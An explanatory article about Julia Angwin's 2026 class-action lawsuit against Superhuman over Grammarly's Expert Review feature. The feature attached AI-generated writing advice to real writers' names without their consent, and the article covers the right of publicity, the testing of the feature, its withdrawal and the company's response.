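# Julia Angwin's lawsuit against Superhuman over Grammarly's "Expert Review"

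## Grammarly, Julia Angwin and the right to control one's name

*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* is a lawsuit over the use of real people's names to sell computer-generated writing advice. In August 2025 Grammarly, a company best known for software that corrects spelling and grammar, introduced Expert Review, a feature that showed users AI-generated suggestions labelled with the names of writers, journalists and academics. Some of them were dead, and the company had not asked the living ones for permission. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist and one of those named, sued the company, by then called Superhuman, in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026. She relies on New York and California laws that restrict the commercial use of a person's name without consent, and she hopes to represent everyone in the United States in the same position. Superhuman disabled the feature the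 day she sued.

Most of the public detail comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by Angwin's lawyers, Peter Romer-Friedman and David Berman. A complaint states what the plaintiff undertakes to prove, not what a court has found. Superhuman's public account is shorter. Casey Newton's column *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, published shortly before the suit, quotes the company's explanation that it meant the tool to help users "discover influential perspectives and scholarship". It also reports a disclaimer on the company's support page that the names did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. Newton is not a neutral witness, since Expert Review had used his name too. After the suit, the company conceded that it "fell short", according to The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit*.

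### Grammarly and its owner

Grammarly began in 2009 as a writing assistant. It works inside a browser, word processor or email window and marks mistakes as people type. The basic version is free. The Pro version, which costs $12 a month according to the complaint, also rewrites sentences, adjusts their tone, checks for plagiarism and generates text on request. Larger organisations can buy an Enterprise edition. The company says more than 40 million people use Grammarly every day. Kieran Barker (2025), who reviewed the product for Carleton College in *Grammarly Revisited*, noted that it drew more web traffic than Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude, though less than ChatGPT. Several universities endorse it, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, which gave the academics on the list a particular reason to mind.

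It is unclear which of these users could see Expert Review. Angwin's lawyers describe it as a tool for paying customers, and Newton came across it on a free trial of the paid product. But Barker, who tried both versions in October 2025, listed only the AI detector and the plagiarism checker as wholly exclusive to Pro. He also found that an advertisement for Pro blocked more than half of all suggestions in the free version. So some people may have seen the experts' names without paying, perhaps as an inducement to upgrade. That would still be a commercial use of the names, but it would make it harder to work out how much subscription money they brought in.

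By 2025 the company wanted to be more than a proofreader. It bought Coda, a maker of collaborative document software. The company dates the deal to January 2025 and Newton dates it to 2024, perhaps because one date is for the agreement and the other for the completion. On 1 July 2025 the company announced that it would buy Superhuman Labs, a start-up with a popular email program, for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Grammarly acquires email client developer Superhuman* (2025). On 29 October it renamed the whole business Superhuman, after the email program, as Mia Goulart reported the next day in *Grammarly Rebrands as Superhuman, Introduces Superhuman Go* (2025).

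Superhuman, the defendant, is the parent company formerly called Grammarly. Its writing assistant is still called Grammarly, and its email program is now Superhuman Mail. In announcing the name change, Grammarly (2025) also introduced Superhuman Go, an assistant that works across the user's programs and coordinates several AI "agents", which carry out tasks for the user. Expert Review came out about two months before the name change, so early accounts of it refer only to Grammarly. Angwin's lawyers wrote their claim to cover the use of names on any of the company's platforms, including Go.

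Superhuman has kept growing since the suit. In June 2026 it announced the purchase of GPTZero, whose software detects AI-generated text and looks for invented citations. Shishir Mehrotra, who was chief executive when the company changed its name, still held the post in November 2026. That month, *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite* (Kyt Dotson, 2026) described an assistant that drafts text in the user's own voice.

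The complaint cites annual revenue of $700 million and $1 billion in financing raised in 2025. Both match figures that Grammarly (2025) published in May of that year, and neither measures what Expert Review earned. The revenue figure covers the entire business and dates from about three months before the feature existed. The $1 billion came from the investment firm General Catalyst, for sales, marketing and acquisitions. According to the news site The Recursive, General Catalyst receives a capped return that depends on the revenue Grammarly generates with the money, and takes no additional stake in the company. For Expert Review, Angwin's lawyers allege only that the company earned "millions of dollars" from subscriptions that included it. They allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show from direct knowledge.

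Newton sees the feature as a desperate move by a company whose product has become a commodity, because anyone with a general-purpose chatbot can already get better editing. He may be right about the product, but the company doesn't appear to be in financial trouble. The Recursive described it in 2025 as profitable, with revenue "well above" $700 million. But its last formal valuation, $13 billion, dates from 2021, before chatbots were in general use.

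Those chatbots and Grammarly's newer features are both built on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a prompt. A model writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Because its training text usually includes a great deal of published writing, it can imitate a well-known author's style or produce advice that the author might plausibly give. It does this without consulting the author, who might have said something entirely different.

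Grammarly's generative features run at least in part on models that other companies built. On an older page about its business product, Grammarly named Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, as its provider "at this time". Superhuman's current list of outside suppliers includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Azure and Baseten under generative AI or model hosting. Neither document links a particular model to Expert Review. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called the business "reselling tokens" at a markup, tokens being the fragments of text by which model providers usually charge. That is a little unfair, since customers also pay for the convenience of having the model inside the document they are writing. It is also irrelevant to the lawsuit, because Grammarly chose to put real people's names on the suggestions and sell the result, whichever model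 wrote them.

### Julia Angwin

Angwin has reported on privacy, technology and business for about 25 years. She has a degree in mathematics from the University of Chicago and an MBA from Columbia. She worked at the *Wall Street Journal* from 2000 to 2013. She was on a team there that won the Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting in 2003, and she led a team investigating privacy that was a finalist for the same prize in 2012. From 2014 to 2018 she was a senior reporter at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, where she again led a team of Pulitzer finalists.

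In 2018 she started The Markup, a newsroom that investigates the effects of technology on society, and in 2024 she started Proof News, a non-profit journalism studio. At the time of the suit she was also a contributing editor for the *New York Times* Opinion section. Her books include *Dragnet Nation* (2014), on mass surveillance, and *Stealing MySpace* (2009).

This biography in the *Class Action Complaint* serves a legal purpose as well as introducing her. Angwin edits other people's writing for a living, so a product that offers editing advice under her name trades on what she is professionally known for. Her lawyers also mention that her reporting on Silicon Valley has routinely taken her to California. Any tie to that state is useful to her because she lives in New York and two of her four claims rest on California's right of publicity law.

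### The right of publicity

Suppose a bakery starts selling "Rosa Marino's Sourdough". Rosa Marino lives nearby and is known locally for her good bread. She has never worked for the bakery, and nobody there asked her about the label. Even if the loaves are excellent, she can object that the shop is using her name to sell bread without her consent and that she gets nothing from it.

The right of publicity is the legal form of that objection: a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, likeness or other marks of identity. In the United States it is mainly a matter of state law, and its scope varies from one state to the next. Angwin's lawyers list four elements for the version that California's courts have developed:

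1. the defendant used the plaintiff's identity;
2. the defendant appropriated the plaintiff's name or likeness to its own advantage;
3. the plaintiff did not consent;
4. the plaintiff suffered an injury.

The bakery plainly meets the first three. The fourth is less obvious because Marino has not lost any money she already had. One answer is that she has lost the fee the bakery would have had to pay if it had asked and she had agreed. Another is that she has lost control, since the neighbours will blame her if the next batch is stale, even though she had no say in the baking. Angwin pleads both kinds of injury. Her lawyers' example of the second is a student who follows advice that appeared under Angwin's name, gets a bad grade and blames her.

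None of the four elements requires that a customer be fooled, which matters for Superhuman's disclaimer. A small-print notice that Marino has no connection with the bakery might stop shoppers from thinking she does, but her name would still be on the bread, and the notice would not amount to her consent.

Angwin also does not need to be famous to have this right. Fame makes a name more valuable, as the California Supreme Court acknowledged in *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures*, a 1979 case quoted in the complaint. The court wrote that the public's reaction to a name gives its owner "commercially exploitable opportunities". In the same passage, it placed the protection of name and likeness at "the heart of the law of privacy", and a private person has privacy to protect too. The right therefore protects both commercial interests and privacy, and Angwin's lawyers invoke both.

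The right has limits. Marino could not use it to stop a newspaper from naming her in an article about local bread, even though the newspaper is sold for profit. Much of the argument over Expert Review is about whether Grammarly used Angwin's name to sell a product, like the label, or to tell users about a writer whose ideas were relevant to their work, like the article.

The right to control one's name is easy to confuse with three other areas of law. Copyright protects what a person has written, so it would cover the prose of Marino's cookbook but not her name. Trademark law protects the signs buyers use to recognise where goods come from, and a claim usually depends on whether buyers are likely to be confused. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and a label that flatters Marino's baking might not harm her reputation.

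Angwin sues under none of the three. Her lawyers allege that Grammarly designed Expert Review so that customers would think the experts had taken part in the advice or were at least associated with it. That comes close to false endorsement, a federal trademark claim against misleading buyers into thinking that a person approves of a product or is connected with it. In this complaint, however, the allegation only supports the publicity claims. Her only other claim, pleaded as a fallback, is for unjust enrichment, which lets a court make a defendant hand over gains that it would be unfair to keep.

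### Suing on behalf of others

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of a group with the same grievance, and the result binds the whole group. Angwin's case is still a proposed class action because a judge must first approve her representing the group, a step known as certification.

Federal courts apply Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to class actions. The group must be too large for everyone to join the suit, its members must share questions of law or fact, and the person who represents them must have a claim typical of theirs and be able to protect their interests. Because Angwin seeks money for the group, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a single case is better than separate ones. Members of a class like this can opt out and keep the right to sue for themselves.

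Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, with a subclass for residents of New York State. Her lawyers estimate that the class has "at least hundreds" of members. They want a class action because any one writer might recover less than it would cost to sue a large company, so most would probably never sue on their own.

The size of the group also helps explain why the case is in federal court, where Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. All of Angwin's claims arise under state law, which state courts usually handle, but federal courts can hear a class action worth more than $5 million when the parties come from different states. Her lawyers give this as their first ground for being in federal court. Their second ground concerns Angwin alone. She is a citizen of New York, Superhuman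 is a citizen of California, and her lawyers put the amount in dispute above $75,000. If the second ground holds, she could pursue her own claim in the same court even if the judge refused to certify the class.

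## How Expert Review put AI advice under real people's names

Grammarly announced Expert Review on 18 August 2025 as one of eight AI agents for students and professionals. The others included a proofreader, a plagiarism checker and a tool that estimates what grade a paper will get. In its press release, Grammarly promised "personalized, topic-specific feedback" that would help writing meet the standards of the user's field. It did not mention that the feedback would appear under the names of real people.

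The full release is still on Business Wire, a service that distributes company announcements. The copy on Grammarly's own website (Grammarly, 2025) still announces eight agents but lists only seven, leaving out Expert Review, and it now promises "high-quality feedback" instead of "expert-level feedback". It is unclear when the company made these changes. Editing a discontinued feature out of a dated announcement is odder than dropping it from a sales page, which would be ordinary.

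According to Grammarly's *Expert Review* product page, free users got up to five suggestions a day and Pro subscribers had no limit. By November 2025, the company had also started offering a test version of the new agents to businesses and educational institutions.

### From draft to suggestion

A user typed or pasted a draft into Grammarly's online document editor and clicked the Expert Review icon. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, the screen then showed that Grammarly was "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". It next displayed the words "Applying ideas from", followed by a name and a short biography. Angwin's biography described her as an investigative journalist, Pulitzer finalist, former editor-in-chief of The Markup and author of notable works on digital privacy.

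Short comments then appeared beside particular passages, each with an expert's name on it. Those under Angwin's name included "Sharpen the opening", "Frame legal stakes succinctly" and "Clarify the 'so what' after each finding". A friend sent her screenshots and videos of them. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) compared them to the comment bubbles in Word or Google Docs. A colleague's name on one of those bubbles normally means the colleague has read the document, but in Expert Review only the software had read it.

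Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, labeled as inspired by the named person. The user could then ask for sample text. In *Grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars*, Jill Walker Rettberg (2026) describes trying this with Kishonna Gray, a scholar of Black gaming culture who was visiting her. They had Grammarly write a 1,000-word essay on Black game studies, ran Expert Review on it and found Gray among the experts. When they pressed "Show example", Grammarly offered a rewritten passage that they could insert into the essay with one more click. A student could therefore produce an essay with "expert" revisions without writing a sentence. Rettberg thought it would be hard to use the tool without just accepting whatever it offered.

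### Who chose the names

Mehrotra said the names came "right from the popular LLMs" (large language models). He was speaking to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge and another of the people named, in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. He compared the feature to asking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini who would be best placed to comment on a piece of writing, and then having the chatbot use those people's most interesting works to give feedback.

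Newton, by contrast, wrote that Grammarly "curated a list of real people" and let its models make up advice on their behalf. But he gives no evidence of a list, and he may only have meant that the company decided to put real people in the product.

The testers' findings fit Mehrotra's account somewhat better. Stevie Bonifield, who tried the feature for The Verge, found outdated job titles in some of the biographies. A model trained on old text will often give a journalist's previous job, while an employee compiling a list in 2025 would more likely have looked up the current one.

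The selection was also erratic. Bonifield found Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic among the experts. But according to Tiffany's account in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), the tool kept showing her other writers, even after she pasted in many of her own articles and some fake ones she had asked a chatbot to write. A model assembling a new panel for each draft would probably behave this way, but software that matched drafts to a long fixed list might behave similarly.

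Alex Gay, a marketing vice president at Superhuman, offered a third explanation, that the experts appeared because their published works were "publicly available and widely cited". TechCrunch's *Grammarly's 'expert review' is just missing the actual experts* repeats it. This is compatible with either account, since widely cited people are the most likely to be named by a model and would also be on an employee's list. It is less convincing for the "more obscure academics" whom Times Higher Education noticed alongside the famous names.

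Mehrotra and Newton could both be partly right, if models proposed the names and staff filtered them. The instructions Superhuman gave the models would settle the question. But even if a model chose the names, the company must have decided to use names. It could instead have built a tool that recommended relevant books, or one that gave the same advice under Grammarly's own name.

It is also unclear how much say users had in choosing the experts. The product page describes a "Choose Experts" button that let users pick from recommended experts, specify a topic or type in names. When Newton tested the tool in March 2026, he could not choose a reviewer and could only refine the results by clicking on topic tags that the software generated, such as "media ethics". Tiffany's efforts with the fake articles suggest that she could not type in her own name either. The company may have removed the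 button by then, or the version they used may not have included it. If the button once worked as the page describes, some of the names came from users rather than from a model or a list.

Writers could not look themselves up either. Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly* pointed out that they had to sign up, run drafts through the tool and see whether their names appeared. Angwin confirmed a few days after suing that no public list existed. The names below are therefore only those that reporters, academics and Angwin's lawyers found.

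| Group | People named in Expert Review |
|---|---|
| Journalists | Julia Angwin, Kat Bailey, John Carreyrou, Katharine Castle, Monica Chin, Wes Fenlon, Lauren Goode, Mark Gurman, Kashmir Hill, Sean Hollister, Richard Leadbetter, Casey Newton, Nilay Patel, David Pierce, Jason Schreier, Mark Spoonauer, Joanna Stern, Kara Swisher, Kaitlyn Tiffany, Tom Warren, Raymond Wong |
| Other living authors, scholars and public figures | Julie Brill, Kate Crawford, Timnit Gebru, Kishonna Gray, N. Katherine Hayles, Mar Hicks, Stephen King, Steven Pinker, Scott Rettberg, TreaAndrea Russworm, Adrienne Shaw, Helen Sword, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Noah Wardrip-Fruin, Claire Wardle, Shoshana Zuboff |
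| Writers and scholars who had died | Pierre Bourdieu, John Dewey, bell hooks, Margaret Mitchell, Carl Sagan, William Strunk Jr. |

Several of these people have made careers out of criticising the technology industry. Zuboff popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", Gebru is a prominent critic of how companies develop AI, and Brill is a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. It's hard to imagine a person deliberately picking them for an unauthorised product, which perhaps gives Mehrotra's account a little more support. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead* noted that Tyson could at least say whether he wanted to be in the tool, while Sagan, who is dead, could not.

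### Check marks and small print

Much of what users saw suggested that the named people had taken part. Swisher's name appeared in blue next to the text. Patel had seen small check marks beside the names, which on social networks usually mean that the platform has confirmed who someone is. Grammarly promised on its product page that using the tool "feels like having trusted expert reviewers by your side". Superhuman's *Expert Review*, the listing in the company's store for AI agents, repeated the line and marked the agent as "Verified". Superhuman used that label to mean that people had reviewed the software for quality and support, not that anyone had checked with the experts.

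Other wording suggested that the experts were not involved. The product page was headed "Feedback inspired by real experts", and further down the company explained that AI generated the suggestions. Inside the tool, the longer suggestions credited a particular work, as in "inspired by John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*". J.W. Brewer, a commenter on Language Log, argued that "inspired by" is a conventional way to signal that the person named has not authorised something, though he acknowledged that the public may not always understand it. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this defence was "garbage", because Grammarly was using scholars' names to make AI feedback feel more credible.

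Newton found Grammarly's disclaimer of any affiliation or endorsement a few hundred words down the support page, where few people would see it while editing. But Mehrotra told The Verge that disclosures at the top and bottom of the suggestions panel made clear that the named people had inspired the advice and that the company had no relationship with them.

Newton, Patel and Angwin's lawyers all quote some form of the "inspired by" wording from the tool itself, so its presence there is not in dispute. Mehrotra's word is the main evidence that the stronger statement, that the company had no relationship with the experts, appeared in the panel as well as on the support page. The disclaimer Newton quotes begins "References to experts in Expert Review", while the version in Wired, which reported on the feature a few days before him, begins "References to experts in this product". There may therefore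 have been two disclaimers in two places, one of them perhaps inside the tool, which would support Mehrotra's account. Dated screenshots of the whole panel would resolve this.

Even by Mehrotra's account, a user who only glanced at the margin might have missed the qualification. Angwin's lawyers say the short comment and the expert's name appeared first, and the "inspired by" line appeared only after a click.

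Mehrotra said that each suggestion came with a clear link to the work behind it, so that users could read the original. But when The Verge tested the feature, the links were often broken or redirected, according to The Verge Today's *Grammarly expert review ai saga* (2026), a copy of The Verge's later summary. One possible reason is that the models supplied the links as well as the names, and a model can easily get a web address wrong when it produces one from memory. A user who followed a dead link could not check whether the expert had written anything that supported the advice.

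### What the experts supposedly advised

Most of the advice was what any editor might say about any draft. Newton tested the tool on a colleague's first draft about a protest at OpenAI. Under Carreyrou's name, it recommended opening with sensory details, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". The stated reason was that Carreyrou immerses readers in vivid detail in *Bad Blood*, his book about the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. Newton thought this was fine as general advice but saw no reason to attach Carreyrou's name to it. A careless reporter could also introduce an error by following it, because a story should mention chalk dust in the air only if there was some.

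The tool also invented a patient under Angwin's name. Given a news article about hospital websites sending sensitive health information to Facebook, it proposed a new first sentence about "Laura", a patient with a chronic condition who books an appointment online and unknowingly reveals her medical details. A button let the user paste the passage straight into the article, though Superhuman could reply that Laura was only an illustration and that a competent reporter would find a real patient. Angwin called this deception, not editing, and an investigative journalist would understandably object to having her name on it.

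In her *New York Times* essay about the suit, Angwin gave another example, a sentence that began "Could Meta be quietly leveraging this intimate information". She found it clunky and oddly unspecific. It also hints that Meta, Facebook's parent company, is engaged in misconduct, which a reporter would need to establish before publishing.

Other people named in the tool, or people who knew them, had similar complaints:

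- **Kara Swisher.** The tool recommended adding a narrative digression and credited her podcast as the inspiration. Newton, who has had real suggestions from Swisher, remembers them as blunt, clear-eyed and funny, and this one as none of those.
- **Nilay Patel.** The advice was to add "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline, supposedly on the strength of his podcast, The Vergecast. Patel said that he had never given such a note in more than 15 years as an editor, and that the podcast is not about editing headlines.
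- **Sean Hollister.** The tool proposed adding context in brackets that was already elsewhere in the draft. Bonifield, whose work the real Hollister has edited, reported that he prefers to cut repetition.
- **Wes Fenlon.** Fenlon (2026), in *First Grammarly cloned me without permission*, objected to a comment under his name that included the phrase "empowers gamers", which he said he would never use.

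The tool sometimes credited several people for very little advice. Fenlon quotes a Wired test in which the tool credited Strunk, who wrote *The Elements of Style*, along with Bourdieu, Mitchell and the writer and professor Virginia Tufte. The advice was "Replace repetition with vivid, varied sentence patterns."

The example from Gray's visit suggests how this could happen. Under her name, the tool recommended being more precise about time, and its sample revision added the words "In the early 2000s". The explanation was that Gray's work is closely tied to its moment, for instance when it connects the experience of Black players to Black Lives Matter. Rettberg thought the advice reasonable but poorly matched to the explanation. Adding a vague date does not make an essay more like Gray's work. The model seems to have produced a generic comment and a largely unrelated explanation that mentioned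 Gray.

Most of these examples come from people who were already angry, and people tend to share the worst outputs. But Barker tested the tool in October 2025, months before the controversy, and reached much the same conclusion. When he gave it his old philosophy paper on a dialogue by Plato, it suggested illustrating Socrates's argument with a modern example and credited the idea to the philosopher John Dewey. Barker called this "not bad advice per se" but not expert-level either. He added that the suggestions depended on the paper's subject, not on what the writer was trying to do.

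Some users were happier. The product page quotes Ruth Oudit, a legal assistant, who said the suggestions on her research proposal were like advice she had received from a mentor. Companies choose their best reviews for such pages, but generic advice can be useful, particularly to inexperienced writers. Mehrotra, however, told The Verge that Expert Review "wasn't good for experts, it wasn't good for users".

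### What published work leaves out

A better language model might write less clumsy comments, but it would still have to use a person's published work to infer how they edit. A finished article usually doesn't show which paragraphs the writer cut, what an editor asked for, or which good lines were the editor's idea. Two editors with very different methods could also produce nearly the same text.

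Newton's edit of the protest story illustrates the problem. He wondered whether the opening could be tighter and whether some background could be cut. He also considered using the protest to introduce the wider backlash against AI, and where the extra analysis would go if he did. He and his colleague then went back and forth for several rounds. Even a model trained on every column Newton has published would have only the results of such exchanges to learn from.

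People also don't necessarily want others to write the way they do. Carreyrou may open a book with vivid scenes and still tell a colleague to put the news in the first sentence. So even a correct description of an author's style may be a poor guide to the advice the author would give.

Mehrotra conceded the main point when Patel complained about the headline advice. He replied that uncovering someone's editing style from their finished work was, in his view, "not possible", and that experts would have to show how they edit. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that each suggestion came from a specific work by a specific person. The work might still have prompted the suggestion, but on his own reasoning it could not show that the person would have made it. Whether such a credit counts as attribution is a separate dispute.

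The objection is weaker for people who have published advice on writing. Strunk set out his rules in a book, and software could apply them to a draft without guessing how he would have edited it. But most of the journalists in the tool were there for their reporting, and Angwin's biography in Expert Review did not mention editing advice.

Other companies have asked the experts to take part. A week after Angwin sued, GPTZero, which Superhuman later bought, offered Fenlon a one-time fee of $2,000 to help build an AI reviewer. He would have defined a few of his editing principles and checked that sample outputs sounded like him. Fenlon found the offer offensive but granted that this tool would at least draw on the process of editing. Kaag spent 30 hours recording his thoughts and answers to questions about one book, Thoreau's *Walden*, for Rebind, a company that sells guided conversations about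 great books. Rebind's chatbot gives readers his commentary word for word.

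## How the feature was exposed, withdrawn and taken to court

Expert Review was available for more than six months before it caused a scandal. Mehrotra told The Verge that it was "a fairly buried feature" with very little usage, and that it took months for anybody to find it. Barker had written about it in October 2025, but he was reviewing software for a college, and the expert who supposedly inspired his feedback was Dewey, who died in 1952. Grammarly had not told the living experts that they were in it, so they had no reason to look.

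Wired reported on the feature on 4 March 2026. In the passage that Language Log quotes, Wired warned readers that the academics and authors the feature offered "have nothing to do with this process". Some were professors who had recently died. Bonifield then tried the tool for The Verge and found several colleagues in it, including Patel, along with journalists from Bloomberg, the *New York Times* and The Atlantic. The Verge published that report on 6 March under the headline "Grammarly is using our identities without permission".

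The people affected now included some with newsletters, podcasts and large audiences. Newton learned from The Verge that he was one of them. On Monday 9 March he tested the tool, asked to interview Mehrotra and was turned down. The company instead sent him a statement in which it conceded that "the product experience can be improved for both users and experts" and said that its goal was to improve Expert Review. It did not apologise or suggest that it might withdraw the feature, but it told Newton that experts who objected could opt out by emailing a special address.

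### The opt-out

The company withdrew the feature at most two days after introducing the opt-out. Bonifield (2026), in *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission*, dates the opt-out to 10 March, a day later than Newton's column.

To use the offer, people had to know that their names were in Expert Review, and they had no list to consult. Newton had read in The Verge that he was among the experts, but he could not get his name to appear when he ran drafts through the tool. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) pointed out that the offer did not help people who had died or writers who weren't following AI news closely.

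Mehrotra told The Verge that the company had logged all interactions with the tool but had not tagged them by expert. With some work, it could presumably have searched the logs for experts' names and written to the people it found.

A list would not have dealt with the more basic objection, that an opt-out treats silence as permission. If the bakery that sells "Rosa Marino's Sourdough" offers to change the label when she writes in, it still uses her name without asking until then, and it keeps whatever it has already earned from it. The A.V. Club mocked Superhuman for letting people "opt out" of a program they had never signed up for. On 10 March, Maureen Ryan (2026), a professional writer for decades, objected more broadly in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* that companies like Grammarly leave it to the people they harm to stop them.

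The statutes Angwin relies on also require consent in advance. California's requires "prior consent" and New York's requires written consent "first obtained", so an email address that opened in March could not provide consent for the previous August.

Mehrotra saw the opt-out as a reasonable first response. He told The Verge that a handful of experts had said they would like to opt out, "and we addressed what they asked for". That may be true of the first few people who contacted the company, but Newton's complaint was that nobody had asked his permission or paid him.

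Mehrotra's earlier career may help explain why he saw it this way. He used to be chief product officer at YouTube, where his team built Content ID, a system that finds copyrighted material in users' videos. He told Patel that YouTube's approach was "When it happens, we are going to help you find it". Superhuman gave the experts no such help. YouTube was also dealing with other people's uploads, whereas Superhuman had built Expert Review itself and could have asked the experts first.

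Angwin's lawsuit would also include people by default if the judge certifies the class. But in a damages class action, the court must first direct the best practicable notice to class members, including individual notice to those the parties can identify with reasonable effort.

### The shutdown and the lawsuit

Angwin read Newton's column on the evening it came out and discovered that the tool had been offering advice in her name too. She recalls being "both honored and appalled" to be included alongside Stephen King and bell hooks. She posted about it on Bluesky, a social network, and a friend suggested that she look into claims over the use of a person's name, image or likeness. She had not known that this area of law existed. After running a few Google searches and reading AI summaries, she concluded that Grammarly appeared to be violating it.

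Angwin hired Romer-Friedman, who about a decade earlier had brought civil rights suits against large technology companies based on her reporting at ProPublica. They filed the complaint on 11 March, two days after the column. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Angwin said she was distressed that a company was selling "an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise".

Angwin's newsletter dates the filing to Thursday, which would be 12 March, and some accounts give 9 March. However, the court's stamp on the *Class Action Complaint* is dated Wednesday, 11 March, and Bloomberg Law's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) also gives Wednesday. The 9 March date is hard to believe because the complaint cites Newton's column of that day, which Angwin did not read until the evening.

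Superhuman announced on the same Wednesday that it was disabling Expert Review. Angwin says the *New York Times* published her essay that Friday, 13 March, but her newsletter was mistaken about the filing, so that date is a little less certain. In the essay, she argued for a federal right of publicity, so that control over one's name would not depend on state law. Such a law would probably come too late to affect her case.

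### Which came first

On 23 March The Verge published Mehrotra's interview on *Decoder*, Patel's podcast. Patel said that Superhuman had discontinued the feature only after the lawsuit. Mehrotra replied, "That's not true, Nilay", and said the company had announced the shutdown "well before there was a lawsuit".

Mehrotra is probably right that the company announced the shutdown before the complaint was filed. Times Higher Education reported this order, in its own words as well as his, and placed both events on 11 March. Bonifield reproduced the company's statements on the shutdown that day without mentioning a lawsuit, which would be a strange omission if the suit were already known. Engadget updated its story about the shutdown at 5:34 p.m. Eastern to add the suit.

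This is better evidence of when reporters heard about the suit than of when Angwin's lawyers filed it. The lawyers could have filed in the morning and told the press in the afternoon. SiliconANGLE reported the opposite order, writing that Superhuman disabled the feature "soon after" Angwin sued, but gave no times. Angwin says only that both happened on the same day.

Her lawyers wrote in the *Class Action Complaint* that Superhuman "continues to use" the experts' names. They evidently finished drafting before they learned of the shutdown, or before it took effect, so the filing could have come a few hours before or after Mehrotra's LinkedIn post. The court's electronic filing receipt and the time of the post should show which came first.

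"Well before" is harder to defend. On Monday the company was still telling Newton that it wanted to improve Expert Review, so it can't have announced the shutdown more than about two days before the suit. All the reports put the announcement on the same day as the suit. In a statement to Times Higher Education published on 12 March, Mehrotra said only that the announcement came "before the claim was filed".

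The order of events is also weak evidence of the motive. Mehrotra told The Verge that he had spent no time on the feature before the complaints, and that he decided it was "off-strategy" once he looked at it. That is plausible for a minor tool at a company with about 1,500 employees. But as the number of angry journalists grew, the company could also have expected one of them to sue. Newton's follow-up column in Platformer, *I have been released from my responsibilities as an unwilling editor*, credits both the chief executive's "overdue reflections" and the lawsuit.

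The order of the two events matters little to the court, because withdrawing the feature would not undo the use of the names between August and March.

### What the company apologised for

Ailian Gan, Superhuman's director of product management, told The Verge on 11 March that the company had "clearly missed the mark" and was sorry. In a longer, more careful LinkedIn post, which Bonifield reproduces, Mehrotra described the critics as experts "concerned that the agent misrepresented their voices". He said the tool was also supposed to bring experts closer to their fans, acknowledged that "we fell short on this" and apologised.

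Read literally, this is an apology for a product that did not deliver its intended benefits. Mehrotra did not say that the company should have asked people before using their names, and he did not offer to pay them. He also presented the complaint as one about accuracy, though many of the experts would have objected even to a perfect imitation. He came closest to acknowledging this when he promised experts "real control over how they want to be represented", which implies that they had lacked it.

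Much of the rest of the post promoted Superhuman's plans for a platform. The Verge Today reported that furious LinkedIn users kept adding criticism after the apology.

Mehrotra's *Decoder* interview had been scheduled about a month earlier as a general conversation about AI and software, and Patel gave him credit for turning up. Mehrotra apologised again, this time for having "under-delivered" for experts, and said several times that Expert Review was a bad feature. He said a small team had launched it, "probably a product manager and a couple engineers".

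But Mehrotra didn't accept that the company had done anything unlawful. He thought the tool credited people for their work and did not impersonate them. Patel argued that reporting what someone had said was meaningfully different from having a model make something up under that person's name. When Patel suggested that Mehrotra seemed unwilling to concede this, Mehrotra answered, "No. I'm not." Patel also asked several times how much the company should pay to use his name. Mehrotra said that experts should be paid when they build an agent for the platform themselves, which meant no payment for the past use of their names.

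He compared the dispute to Viacom's copyright suit against YouTube. He said YouTube won that case but still chose to do more for creators than the law required. He told The Verge that Superhuman had likewise not fallen below the legal standard and wanted to be well above it.

The company has apologised for the product but denied the legal claims, which Mehrotra called "without merit" in his statement to Times Higher Education. The two positions are compatible, because a feature can be bad without being illegal. The apology did not cover the lack of consent that people were angry about. An executive who said publicly that the company had needed permission would give Angwin's lawyers evidence.

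### What has replaced Expert Review

Superhuman said it was disabling Expert Review to "reimagine" it. On LinkedIn, Mehrotra described the new version as part of a platform on which anyone could build agents that work inside other programs, as Grammarly does. A professor might build one that comments on students' essays. Experts would choose whether to take part, shape how the software represented their knowledge and control their own business model.

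Some of this already existed in March. Mehrotra told The Verge that experts could build agents for the company's store and receive a share of the revenue, and that some had done so, though he named none. Patel asked why the company had used his name for free if it had a system for paying people. Mehrotra replied that the system did not exist when the company built Expert Review. That is a fair answer about August 2025, but a less satisfying one for the months that followed, because the store listed Expert Review itself. It is unclear whether the store could pay experts at that point.

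As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Superhuman has released a redesigned Expert Review. The company's home page, Grammarly's *Free AI Writing Assistance*, listed four agents in its menu as it stood in October:

- Resume Builder
- Citation Finder
- AI Grader
- Reader Reactions

The menu may not list everything the company offers, but none of these names suggests advice from a particular writer. The personal assistant that Superhuman unveiled in November imitates the user's own voice, so it avoids the problem of using someone else's.

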